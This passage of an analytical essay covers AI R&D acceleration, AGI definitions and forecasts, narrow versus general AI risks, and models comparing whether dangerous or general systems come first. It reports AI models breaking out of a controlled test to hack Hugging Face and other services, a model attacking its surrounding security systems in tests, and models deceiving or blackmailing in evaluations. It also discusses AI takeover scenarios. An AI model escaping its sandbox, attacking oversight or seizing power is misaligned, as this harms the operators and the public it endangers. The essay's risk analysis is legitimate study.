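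This seems to conflict with the straight line in Epoch's data because the two groups looked at different models. Epoch tracks released models, while METR included some that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

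Anthropic employees who use its most capable internal model report being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is much more than the doubling in the pace of progress. The gap may be partly because people overestimate how much a tool helps them, and these figures came from informal polls and interviews. Both numbers could also be right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, took as long as before, the whole would take about half as long. However, METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further.

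Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions by arguing that revealing what drives the speedup would help other companies go faster.

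Anthropic's public statements had also been more cautious than its private ones. In an August report, the company said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July.

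OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first public model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, in a safety report quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

These reports are compatible with what Yang and colleagues found. People still direct the research at Anthropic and use AI mainly as an assistant. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. An assistant that writes code and runs experiments can double the pace of a search without proposing anything unusual. If the current approach has a limit, a faster search will reach it sooner, leaving developers more time to try something else.

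### When do people expect general intelligence?

Some people think AGI may already exist. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on the model as the first AGI. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term". OpenAI's charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Hong's results are evidence against Brockman's claim, since a later version of Astra fell short of the standard for employees at one research organisation.

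Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, disputed that Astra is AGI. He has argued for years that such systems are too unreliable to trust, because they make confident mistakes in situations unlike those they were trained on. He is right that a small error rate can make a capable system fail at long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will complete a 100-step task correctly only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 90% of the time. A small improvement in reliability can therefore greatly extend what a system can do, and METR's time horizons suggest that this has been happening.

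Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has a deeper objection. In *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, published by the French outlet Alliancy in September 2026, he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a machine must learn how the physical world works in order to predict the results of its actions, and that it can't learn this well enough from text. If he is right, language models are a local optimum. Their rising scores don't refute him, since most of the tests measure what can be done with text and code. His view would be easier to assess if he named a test that language models will keep failing. Astra's success in games without instructions counts somewhat against him, because Astra had to work out what its actions did.

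The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert predicted AGI by 2050, and the median *superforecaster*, a person with an unusually good record of predictions, predicted it by 2047. The institute set a high bar for AGI, requiring a system to do better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave a median chance of 80%. Together, these answers imply that the experts saw a roughly 40% chance of such a system by 2050. The institute has since said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

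Others expect much faster change. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. A system could reach this milestone without being generally intelligent, because AI research is a single field in which computers can check much of the work. The institute's experts were predicting a broader system that would also outdo nearly every lawyer, accountant and historian.

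Different definitions explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, but probably not all of it. People also disagree about whether the trend will continue, and careful forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated it. Greenblatt had seen good arguments that AI could manage eight-hour tasks by August 2025, but AI fell well short. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt then expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2.

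## Can an AI system cause great harm without being general?

An AI system can cause great harm without being general, usually because people supply the abilities it lacks. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century without any intelligence. But it already existed and spread by itself, whereas a narrow AI system does only part of a job, and someone or something else has to do the rest.

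### Three routes to harm

People can *misuse* a capable tool. They can put *misplaced trust* in a flawed system by letting it control something important. A system can also pursue *harmful ends* against the wishes of the people who run it.

To enable misuse, an AI system needs only the abilities its user lacks. An expert with a laboratory might need help with one difficult step, and a narrow tool could provide it. A beginner would need help with nearly every step, including unforeseen problems, and that takes something closer to a general-purpose model. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* similarly distinguishes language models, which lower the barriers for people with little expertise, from biological design tools, which raise the limit of what capable people can do.

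A system can be even less capable and still cause great harm if people trust it too much. It only has to be good enough for people to rely on it, and the harm then depends on what they let it control.

A system with harmful goals needs the broadest abilities because people will try to stop it. It has to anticipate what they will do, get resources and recover when a plan fails.

### The case for worrying about narrow systems

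Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the debate about AGI distracts people from threats that should concern them even if they think AGI is far away. According to the article, an expert who wanted to create a new biological weapon would need only a model with powerful biological abilities. Damaging cyberattacks wouldn't require AGI either, and neither would helping non-experts build a dirty bomb.

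These examples need different amounts of generality. The expert already knows how to run a laboratory, so a narrow tool might be enough. The non-experts would need advice on many problems. The toddler is dangerous because somebody else made the gun, loaded it and left it within reach, so the comparison works best when the tool does the hardest part of the job. Transformer also accepts that some risks, such as people losing control of AI, depend on AGI.

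Some writers on AI risk suggest that developers could also train a narrow system to manipulate people. There is plenty of data on how people respond to messages, human psychology changes slowly, and a system can influence one person without understanding much else about the world. A political campaign might use a weak version on millions of voters, while a lobbyist might use a stronger one on a single politician.

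However, people would probably defend themselves. Governments could ban the stronger version, and colleagues might notice a politician suddenly acting out of character. Mass propaganda would be harder to ban but would have less effect on each person. It could badly damage a country's politics without directly causing a catastrophe.

Narrow systems could also help a small group hold power. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. If one system recognises faces, another reads messages and a third steers armed drones, a dictator needs fewer of these people. None of these systems is general, but together they could make a dictatorship very hard to overthrow.

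It is less clear how a group would get that much power. Economic inequality alone might not be enough in a country where poorer people can still vote for redistribution. The most extreme version, a permanent world government by a few people, seems to require AI that gives them a decisive advantage over every rival, and narrow systems might well not be enough for that.

A narrow system could also make war more likely without anyone intending it. Countries with nuclear weapons deter one another partly by being able to retaliate after an attack. If one country built a system that could find all of another's missile submarines, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and be tempted to strike first. The system would only have to be good at finding submarines. These scenarios are all speculative, and there is more evidence about tools that design molecules and proteins.

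### Forty thousand molecules

The best-known test of a narrow tool took place at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new drugs. The organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference had asked the company to discuss how people might misuse such technology. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company's researchers changed software that normally avoids toxic molecules so that it favoured them. Within hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including a known nerve agent and new molecules that appeared to be even more toxic.

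The researchers didn't make or test any of the new molecules, so the toxicity of those molecules is only the software's prediction, although King's College London calls the molecules "highly toxic". *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, concludes that the experiment showed how easily people can redirect such a tool but didn't show that the new molecules are toxic.

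In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) agrees that the redirection was easy but argues that virtually all the molecules would be useless in practice. Toxicity models can't reliably predict whether anyone could make a molecule at reasonable cost, and they ignore most of the other properties a weapon needs. There is also little demand for new nerve agents, since the existing ones are lethal enough.

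Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, take the experiment more seriously and call it a wake-up call. But they agree that known chemical weapons are easier to use than new ones. They also point out that early fears about 3D printing helping people make equipment for such weapons had not come true by 2022.

These objections make the number 40,000 much less significant. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* lists the current obstacles to making chemical weapons as specialised equipment, regulated ingredients and *tacit* expertise, the practical skill people learn by doing a job. These obstacles, rather than a shortage of designs, prevent most people from making such weapons. The drug company's software did not address them, but the paper warns that general-purpose models are gradually weakening them.

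However, the experiment supports part of the second claim, that dangerous designs are easy to reach. A small change turned a useful drug-discovery system into one that searched for poisons. Anyone looking for a harmful system of this kind can start from a beneficial one that other people have spent years developing.

### Biological design tools

Biological tools could be more dangerous than chemical ones because some biological agents, such as viruses, can spread from person to person.

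The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) assesses three ways in which people might misuse tools designed for biology. The National Academies advise the US government on science, and they reached these conclusions in early 2025:

| Possible misuse | What the tools could do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Designing toxins | Design new toxins and redesign known ones | The threat would probably stay local |
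| Making an existing pathogen more harmful | Perhaps predict a few specific features | Too little data, and complex biology |
| Designing a new virus | Nothing yet | No known data suitable for training such a tool |

The easiest misuse was therefore likely to have the smallest effect. The National Academies thought that a tool able to design a new virus would increase risk the most, because a virus could cause an epidemic or a pandemic. They also stressed that a design can't cause harm until someone physically produces it, which remained a major obstacle.

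Part of this assessment soon went out of date. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues report the first complete virus genomes designed with this kind of AI. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and 16 of them worked in the laboratory. McCarty, in *AI-Designed Phages*, explains that this was a significant step because there had been little evidence that a model could design a working genome. AI models were already very good at designing proteins, but a protein is a single self-contained chain, while even the simplest genomes contain several genes.

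The researchers used a known virus as a template, which is far from inventing one from nothing. The experiment also took a good deal of laboratory work. According to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, the team made nearly 300 of the designs to get 16 that worked, or about one in 19. CAS adds that as genomes get longer, the number of designs someone has to make and test rises much faster than the cost of computing. The team's purpose was medical, and a mixture of the new viruses killed bacteria that had become resistant to the original virus.

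Automation could reduce the need for laboratory workers. *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics* (Wang, Huot and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a model proposes proteins, an experimental pipeline tests them and the model uses the results to propose better ones. These systems speed up work on vaccines but create new opportunities for misuse. If they became cheap and widely available, a person would need less skill to misuse them, but would still need equipment, materials and a motive.

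Many of the design tools are easy to get. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, so anyone could download and change them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same percentage and reports that 23% of leading tools have high misuse potential.

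The matching figures suggest that both reports describe the same analysis. If so, the dangerous group contained only 13 tools, of which eight were fully open. Accessibility also counted towards a tool's misuse potential, so it isn't surprising that many tools in the group were accessible. A separate survey of 375 biological tools, also cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that only 3% had any safeguards.

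Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers request, which provides another chance to stop misuse. But *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* warns that current checks may miss designs that don't resemble anything known. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls the evidence on whether AI could soon help people develop biological weapons "limited and contested". That description also fits the evidence on narrow tools. They have clearly become better at design, but nobody has shown that they make a whole attack much easier.

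### Trusting a simple system too much

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Both had a program called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On each flight, the sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

MCAS followed fixed rules and learned nothing from data, so few people would call it AI. It was extremely narrow, taking a few measurements and moving one part of the plane. It killed hundreds of people because Boeing had given it control over something critical and let it rely on one sensor at a time. Regulators around the world then grounded the plane, which prevented further crashes.

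A similarly narrow system could do far more damage if people connected it to something more dangerous. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If the system had been able to launch Soviet missiles automatically, its error could have started a nuclear war.

Ordinary precautions against this danger may not be enough, though the case for relying on them is reasonable. Engineers know about the danger and would be reluctant, for instance, to let a single AI system run a whole electrical grid, and the public already distrusts AI. But aviation takes safety more seriously than almost any other industry, and its precautions failed twice before regulators grounded the 737 MAX.

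The premise that flawed systems can pass for general ones gives some support to the claim that AI can be dangerous without being general. If people mistake a flawed system for a general intelligence, they may give it work that requires general intelligence and discover its weaknesses only when it fails.

### Tools and the people who use them

Others reply that narrow tools make people more powerful but don't have harmful intentions. Marcus (2025), in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, argues that specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won't deceive or blackmail people, as some general-purpose models have in tests, because they operate within much narrower limits. On this view, preventing misuse means stopping dangerous people, as police and arms inspectors already try to do.

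This is right about where the intention comes from, but a tool can still greatly increase the danger by giving more people the ability to act on it. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass death. If 10,000 people have the skill to cause it, and skill is unrelated to intention, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them also wants to. If a tool extends the skill to ten million people, about ten of them will have both.

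The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks this kind of power is the main danger. In *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), he argues that people who find a rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed the whole risk, because advanced AI would also make dangerous technology easier to create. His argument is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that outperforms people in most areas, so it doesn't show that a narrow tool could cause great harm.

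Nielsen's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with more than 10,000 members, some of them scientifically trained. He cites the historian Charles Townshend, who writes that police found the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens and affected thousands.

The cult had the intention, the money and the chemical, but it fell far short of its aim. This may suggest that great harm is hard to cause even with a weapon. Nielsen worries that AI could supply the competence that such groups lack. Both conclusions are plausible, but a tool that only designs molecules would not have solved the cult's problem, since the cult already had a deadly chemical. An adviser that could help with planning, engineering and secrecy would have been more useful, but it would need a much broader set of abilities.

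### Does a takeover require broad ability?

To take over the world, an AI system would have to seek power and be able to defeat everyone who resisted. People who fear a takeover sometimes argue that most possible AIs would have goals that conflict with ours. Some sceptics reply that most possible AIs would also be incapable of taking over. Humans are generally intelligent, but none of the eight billion of us could defeat the rest of humanity alone.

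Neither count is enough to predict what will happen, because developers select for both good behaviour and ability. The outcome depends on which they achieve first. The sceptics think good behaviour is likely to come first, because an AI that tried to seize power too early would fail and alert everyone. Governments would then impose stricter rules and researchers would study what had gone wrong, making the next attempt harder.

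One critic replied that if the first hostile AI fails, people will build a more capable one. The sceptics answer that after a disaster people would build it differently and guard it more carefully. Another critic doubted that early failures would help much. A weak AI might gamble on an early attempt because it expected stronger AIs to replace it soon. People would then have little time to use the warning if those stronger AIs were also hostile, and might not have needed it if they were safe.

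The disagreement about generality matters more here. Sceptics note that complex programs have bugs and that a system can excel in one area and fail in others, as a chess program does. They also expect specialised AIs to outperform a general one in each area, so a single AI trying to take over would face better specialists. Their critics reply that chess is a poor comparison because companies want AI that can plan, persuade, do research and run large organisations, all of which would help in a takeover. General-purpose models also tend to improve in many areas at once, as GPT-4 did over GPT-3.

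Both sides assume that a takeover would need a wide range of abilities, and a simple calculation shows why. If a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, a system with a 95% chance of success at nine of them and a 5% chance at the tenth will complete the plan about 3% of the time. If a person with a 95% chance of success does the tenth step instead, the figure rises to about 60%. Human help therefore makes a system with one serious weakness much more dangerous.

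Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that a system could be a serious threat without being fully general. A system that couldn't write poetry or fold clothes might still win a contest for resources if it had a good memory, reacted quickly and planned better than people. Likewise, an army can win a war without being better than its enemy in every way. The system's surroundings matter too, since even a very capable AI could do little in seventeenth-century London with no internet to act through.

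The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that a narrow system could take over. Nintil suggests imagining a system that can do any mental task a living person can do, a hundred times faster. A system with a few gaps in its abilities would still count as general if it could do most intellectual tasks. So would a group of specialised programs coordinated by another program, if together they could do most intellectual tasks, even if no single program was general.

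### From local harm to extinction

A narrow system can kill hundreds of people, as the 737 MAX crashes showed. It could kill thousands without any new ability if people relied on a faulty program in enough aeroplanes, hospitals or factories.

To harm millions of people, an AI system would need something that multiplies its effect, such as a contagious disease, a nuclear arsenal or a government. A narrow system could contribute decisively by designing the disease or setting off a false alarm. But people would have to provide the laboratory, the weapons or the orders, and they would have many opportunities to stop. The evidence so far shows this kind of harm is possible, but not how likely it is.

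Causing extinction is harder still. A disease that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million survivors, many of them in places that are hard to reach. More would die as food supplies and hospitals failed, but some would probably adapt. Something that set out to kill them all would have to find them, respond to their defences and keep going for years. That seems to require general intelligence, whether in a machine or in people.

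The exception would be what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of ending humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that undiscovered technologies of this kind exist. If he is right, a narrow system that found one could cause human extinction with the help of a single person. Nielsen says we don't yet know of any such recipe.

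## Which is likely to come first, a dangerous system or a general one?

A dangerous system existed by September 2026, if OpenAI's assessment of its own model is right. Whether a general one came earlier depends on the definition of general intelligence. Some researchers argued in early 2026 that AGI already existed, and others still disagree.

### Why harm might be easier

A dangerous system needs to be good at only one harmful thing, while a general system has to be good at most intellectual tasks. Suppose there are 20 abilities, any one of which would make a system dangerous, and a new system has a 5% chance of having each. If the chances are independent, it has a 64% chance of having at least one of the 20, but only about a 1 in 10^26 chance of having them all. But if the abilities always came together, both chances would be 5%, and a dangerous system would not come before a general one.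 The number of ways to cause harm matters less when abilities tend to go together.

A system can also be dangerous without being reliable. A program that succeeds in only 1% of its attempts to break into a computer has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, while an assistant that gets 99% of its tasks right has only a 5% chance of completing 300 of them without a mistake. Low reliability is less of a problem for attackers who can keep trying, but someone who releases a disease or tries to seize power may get only one attempt before others respond. Repeated attempts also help less when they all fail for the same reason.

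Some people may also be looking for ways to cause harm. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development." That wording doesn't show whether the scientists intended harm. But someone who wanted a weapon might not need much computing power. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* says that a fairly lightweight model trained on biological data can design new viruses that infect bacteria, whereas progress in general AI depends on massive computing power.

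### Danger is a small target too

Most possible programs are harmless because they do nothing useful to anyone, including criminals. A harmful program has to work even when people are trying to stop it.

Those people can also make a dangerous program harmless. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli has since released updated versions, so an attack program that depended on the flaw would fail wherever people had installed the update. General intelligence doesn't face this kind of opposition, because people don't try to make tasks such as arithmetic harder when a machine learns to do them.

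Whether a dangerous system or a general one comes first also depends on how hard people look for each. Suppose 10 designs in a million are dangerous and 1 in a million is general. If people who want to cause harm try 1,000 designs a year and people who want general intelligence try 100,000, they should find an average of 0.01 dangerous designs and 0.1 general ones a year. A general design would probably come first, even though general designs are ten times rarer. AI companies openly try to build general intelligence, and far fewer people openly try to build systems that cause catastrophes.

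This example assumes that people looking for general intelligence never find a dangerous system on the way. That assumption is doubtful, and people who want to cause harm can also misuse systems that others have built.

### A simple model of the order

We can separate the question of which comes first from the question of whether either comes at all. Suppose that three kinds of system arrive at random, each at a constant yearly rate:

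- d is the rate for systems that are dangerous but not general.
- g is the rate for systems that are general but not dangerous.
- c is the rate for systems that are both.

A rate of 0.10 means roughly a 10% chance each year. If the arrivals are independent, the chance that nothing has arrived after t years is e^(−(d + g + c)t). The chance that a dangerous system comes strictly first, before any general one, is

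d / (d + g + c).

This is like drawing tickets from a bag with 10 red tickets for d, 5 blue ones for g and 5 purple ones for c. The first ticket drawn has a 10 in 20 chance of being red, no matter how often someone draws.

| d | g | c | Danger strictly first | General strictly first | Both at once | Any arrival within a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% | 25% | 25% | Over 99.9% |
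| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 86% |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0 | 99% | 1% | 0% | About 10% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 50% | 0% | 50% | Over 99.9% |

Each rate in the second row is a tenth of the corresponding rate in the first. The order stays the same, but the average wait for the first arrival rises from 5 years to 50.

If the yearly chance of a dangerous system arriving (d) is 0.001 and the yearly chance of a general one (g) is 0.00001, the dangerous system comes first 99% of the time, but there is a 90% chance that neither arrives within a century. If general intelligence is extremely hard to find, g is tiny. A smaller g makes it more likely that a dangerous system would come first, but it gives no reason to expect one soon, because it doesn't change d.

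The last row covers the view that every general system is dangerous. In that case g is zero, so general intelligence can't come strictly first.

Nobody knows the real rates, and they surely change over time. If all three rise or fall in the same proportion, the chances of each order stay the same and only the timing changes. Those chances change if, say, better computer security lowers d while g keeps rising. A more serious problem is that the model treats the arrivals as separate events, although developers may reach a dangerous system and a general one by the same route.

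### Astra and the July attack

OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous abilities include a level called "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

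On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

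This is strong evidence of ability, although it comes from the company that built the model. OpenAI had some reason not to exaggerate, because the designation required it to add safeguards, and it delayed parts of the release while it added them. But describing a model as alarmingly powerful can also be good publicity.

The public can't freely use all of these abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes the restrictions, which may also mistakenly interrupt harmless work. When OpenAI tested ways of tricking its models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% matters because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request, although OpenAI also has separate systems that look for misuse. Safeguards make harm less likely but don't remove the ability, and they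 might no longer work if someone stole the model.

In July, OpenAI's models had already broken out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra took no part, so the attack didn't require a model that OpenAI had rated Critical. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the attack. The five break-ins were far from a catastrophe, but they show that AI agents can do harm without anyone asking them to.

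OpenAI then built a test of whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. With its usual safeguards removed, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. Astra, which had the greater ability to cause harm, therefore behaved better in these tests, though it would still be more useful to someone who wanted to misuse it.

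### Weapons and novices

The evidence about biological and chemical weapons is weaker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds:

| Threshold | What the model could do | Anthropic's judgment of Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | Reached |
| CB-2 | Replace the rare experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons | Not reached, "with some uncertainty" |

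Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on hard scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 in an earlier exercise with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 people who worked on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

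So the model seems to save experts a lot of time, but it doesn't yet give them plans that are likely to work. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. Without a clear standard, deciding whether a model crosses a threshold is partly a matter of judgment, and two careful companies could rate the same model differently.

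Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether language models helped novices do laboratory work, and found no significant benefit on their main measure. This is evidence against assuming that a model's knowledge will turn into practical skill. The trial was a more direct test than asking a model questions about biology, because people had to do the work by hand.

The trial used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than the models of late 2026. A trial can also miss a real benefit if it has too few participants. And CB-1 concerns people with a basic technical background, who may be able to use advice that a complete novice can't. The result is therefore compatible with Anthropic's judgment, but it's a good reason to want trials of newer models before relying on that judgment.

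### Dangerous before general, or dangerous because more general?

The systems that prompted these warnings are all general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed and its first to reach the Critical level. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. This model needs restrictions in biology and cybersecurity, and it also solved two open problems about black holes and helped engineers rewrite old software.

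One explanation is that a system can become dangerous while it still has serious gaps, and these models reached that point before becoming general. The other is that they became dangerous by becoming more general. Breaking into a well-protected computer system takes programming, planning, persistence and the ability to recover from mistakes, and a model that gets better at these will also get better at many harmless tasks.

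Mythos 5.2's weaknesses support the second explanation. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic reports "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers with little relevance and overestimating the novelty of small changes to existing work. These are faults of judgment rather than gaps in its knowledge of biology, and they would also weaken the work of a historian or lawyer. If poor judgment keeps the model below CB-2, improving its judgment would make it both more dangerous and more general.

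General-purpose systems can also outperform specialised ones. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that, in a test, Fable 5.2 controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most AI systems built specifically to control robots. If the same is true of harmful abilities, the first system to have them may well be a general-purpose one.

Cyberattacks could be an exception. A computer can immediately check whether an attack on software has worked, so developers can give a model a lot of practice. They could test the two explanations by training a model almost entirely on software. If it reached the Critical level but was still very poor at law and history, breadth wasn't necessary. If it fell well short of a general-purpose model trained with the same resources, breadth probably helped.

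Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) assigns less risk to systems that fall short of general intelligence. It counts models such as GPT-4 as narrow and argues that any harm they do will stay within particular domains, even if its consequences are dire. But software is a single domain, and hospitals, banks and power stations all depend on it. Brookings also judged in July 2025 that AI companies weren't very close to building a system that could threaten people, but OpenAI rated Astra Critical less than 14 months later.

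If models become dangerous by becoming more general, the search is more like climbing a ladder than drawing tickets from a bag. Suppose danger is on rung 60 and general intelligence on rung 90, and that the search has the same chance of getting from each rung to the next:

| Chance of reaching each next rung | Reaches danger | Reaches general intelligence | Stops in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 55% | 40% | 14% |
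| 95% | 5% | 1% | 4% |

A dangerous system always comes before a general one on this ladder. In the rate model, we could lower g without changing d, but here anything that makes the shared rungs harder to climb makes both systems less likely. Someone who thinks the search will produce a dangerous system but never a general one has to believe that the search will stop between rungs 60 and 90.

That belief is easier to defend for cyberattacks than it used to be. If OpenAI is right about Astra, the search has already found a system capable of dangerous cyberattacks, and we would still have that system if the search stopped permanently tomorrow and no one ever built a general one. For new biological weapons, Anthropic judges that the search hasn't yet reached a dangerous system, and it could still stop before it does.

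### Has general intelligence already arrived?

All this assumes that AI has not yet reached general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes an early 2026 commentary in *Nature* in which philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and linguist Leon Bergen argued that it already has.

They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. Their main argument is that we should judge machines as we judge each other, by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving. We don't examine a colleague's brain to check that they understand something, and language models have passed harder tests than we normally set for people.

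They also reply to several objections, arguing that a model's mistakes don't disqualify it from being intelligent, since people make confident mistakes too. A system that only answers questions could still be intelligent, like the Oracle of Delphi. It also doesn't need a body, since we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio.

Several commenters on the Daily Nous post weren't convinced, although Martin Peterson was. Tim Maudlin pointed out that a large enough table of stored answers could in principle handle any typed conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. When a person answers well, we also know that they have a human brain and aren't looking up the answers, and this properly affects what we conclude. Daniel Story argued that if general intelligence means doing almost everything a human mind can do, and some of that involves controlling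 a body, then the alien might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent.

Story's point is good, but it matters less if the definition covers only intellectual tasks. Maudlin is right that behaviour alone can't prove intelligence, but in practice nobody could build a lookup table that size, and a model that solves an unfamiliar problem can't have just looked up the answer. The stronger objection to the commentary is about the range of tasks, because "almost all" is a demanding standard. Even the leading models of late 2026 did not meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

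Maudlin's table would be just as dangerous as a mind that gave the same answers. A cyberattack does the same damage whether or not the attacker truly understands anything. If general intelligence requires the right kind of inner process and danger doesn't, that requirement reduces the number of systems that count as general without making any system safer.

Astra's release brought more claims that AGI had arrived. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, announced its arrival on 6 September, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Both also lead companies that profit from enthusiasm about AI.

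Marcus disagreed with Huang. He estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). The article adds that the list is a proposal, not an accepted standard. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI either. It expects a future AGI to solve its games with the Standard harness, and Astra fell well short of that. The business school professor Ethan Mollick takes a position in between, calling Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", meaning it is excellent at some things and poor at others.

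The order of arrival therefore depends on both definitions:

| Who decides what is general | What counts as dangerous | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Danks and colleagues | Critical in cybersecurity | General |
| ARC Prize or Marcus | Critical in cybersecurity | Dangerous |
| Chen, Danks and colleagues | CB-2 for new weapons | General |
| ARC Prize or Marcus | CB-2 for new weapons | Neither yet |

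If Chen, Danks and colleagues are right, general systems existed for at least seven months before OpenAI rated any of its models Critical. The first general systems would then not have been dangerous by that standard, which is evidence against the view that every general system must be dangerous. If we lower the threshold for danger to killing hundreds of people, a dangerous system came first, because the simple program in the Boeing 737 MAX predates all of these models.

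If AGI has not arrived, which is the more common view, then a dangerous system did come first in cybersecurity. But Astra is close enough to being general that some serious people think it already is. This is very different from the original worry, which was that the search would miss general intelligence and find something narrow and harmful instead.

### Do early harms slow the search?

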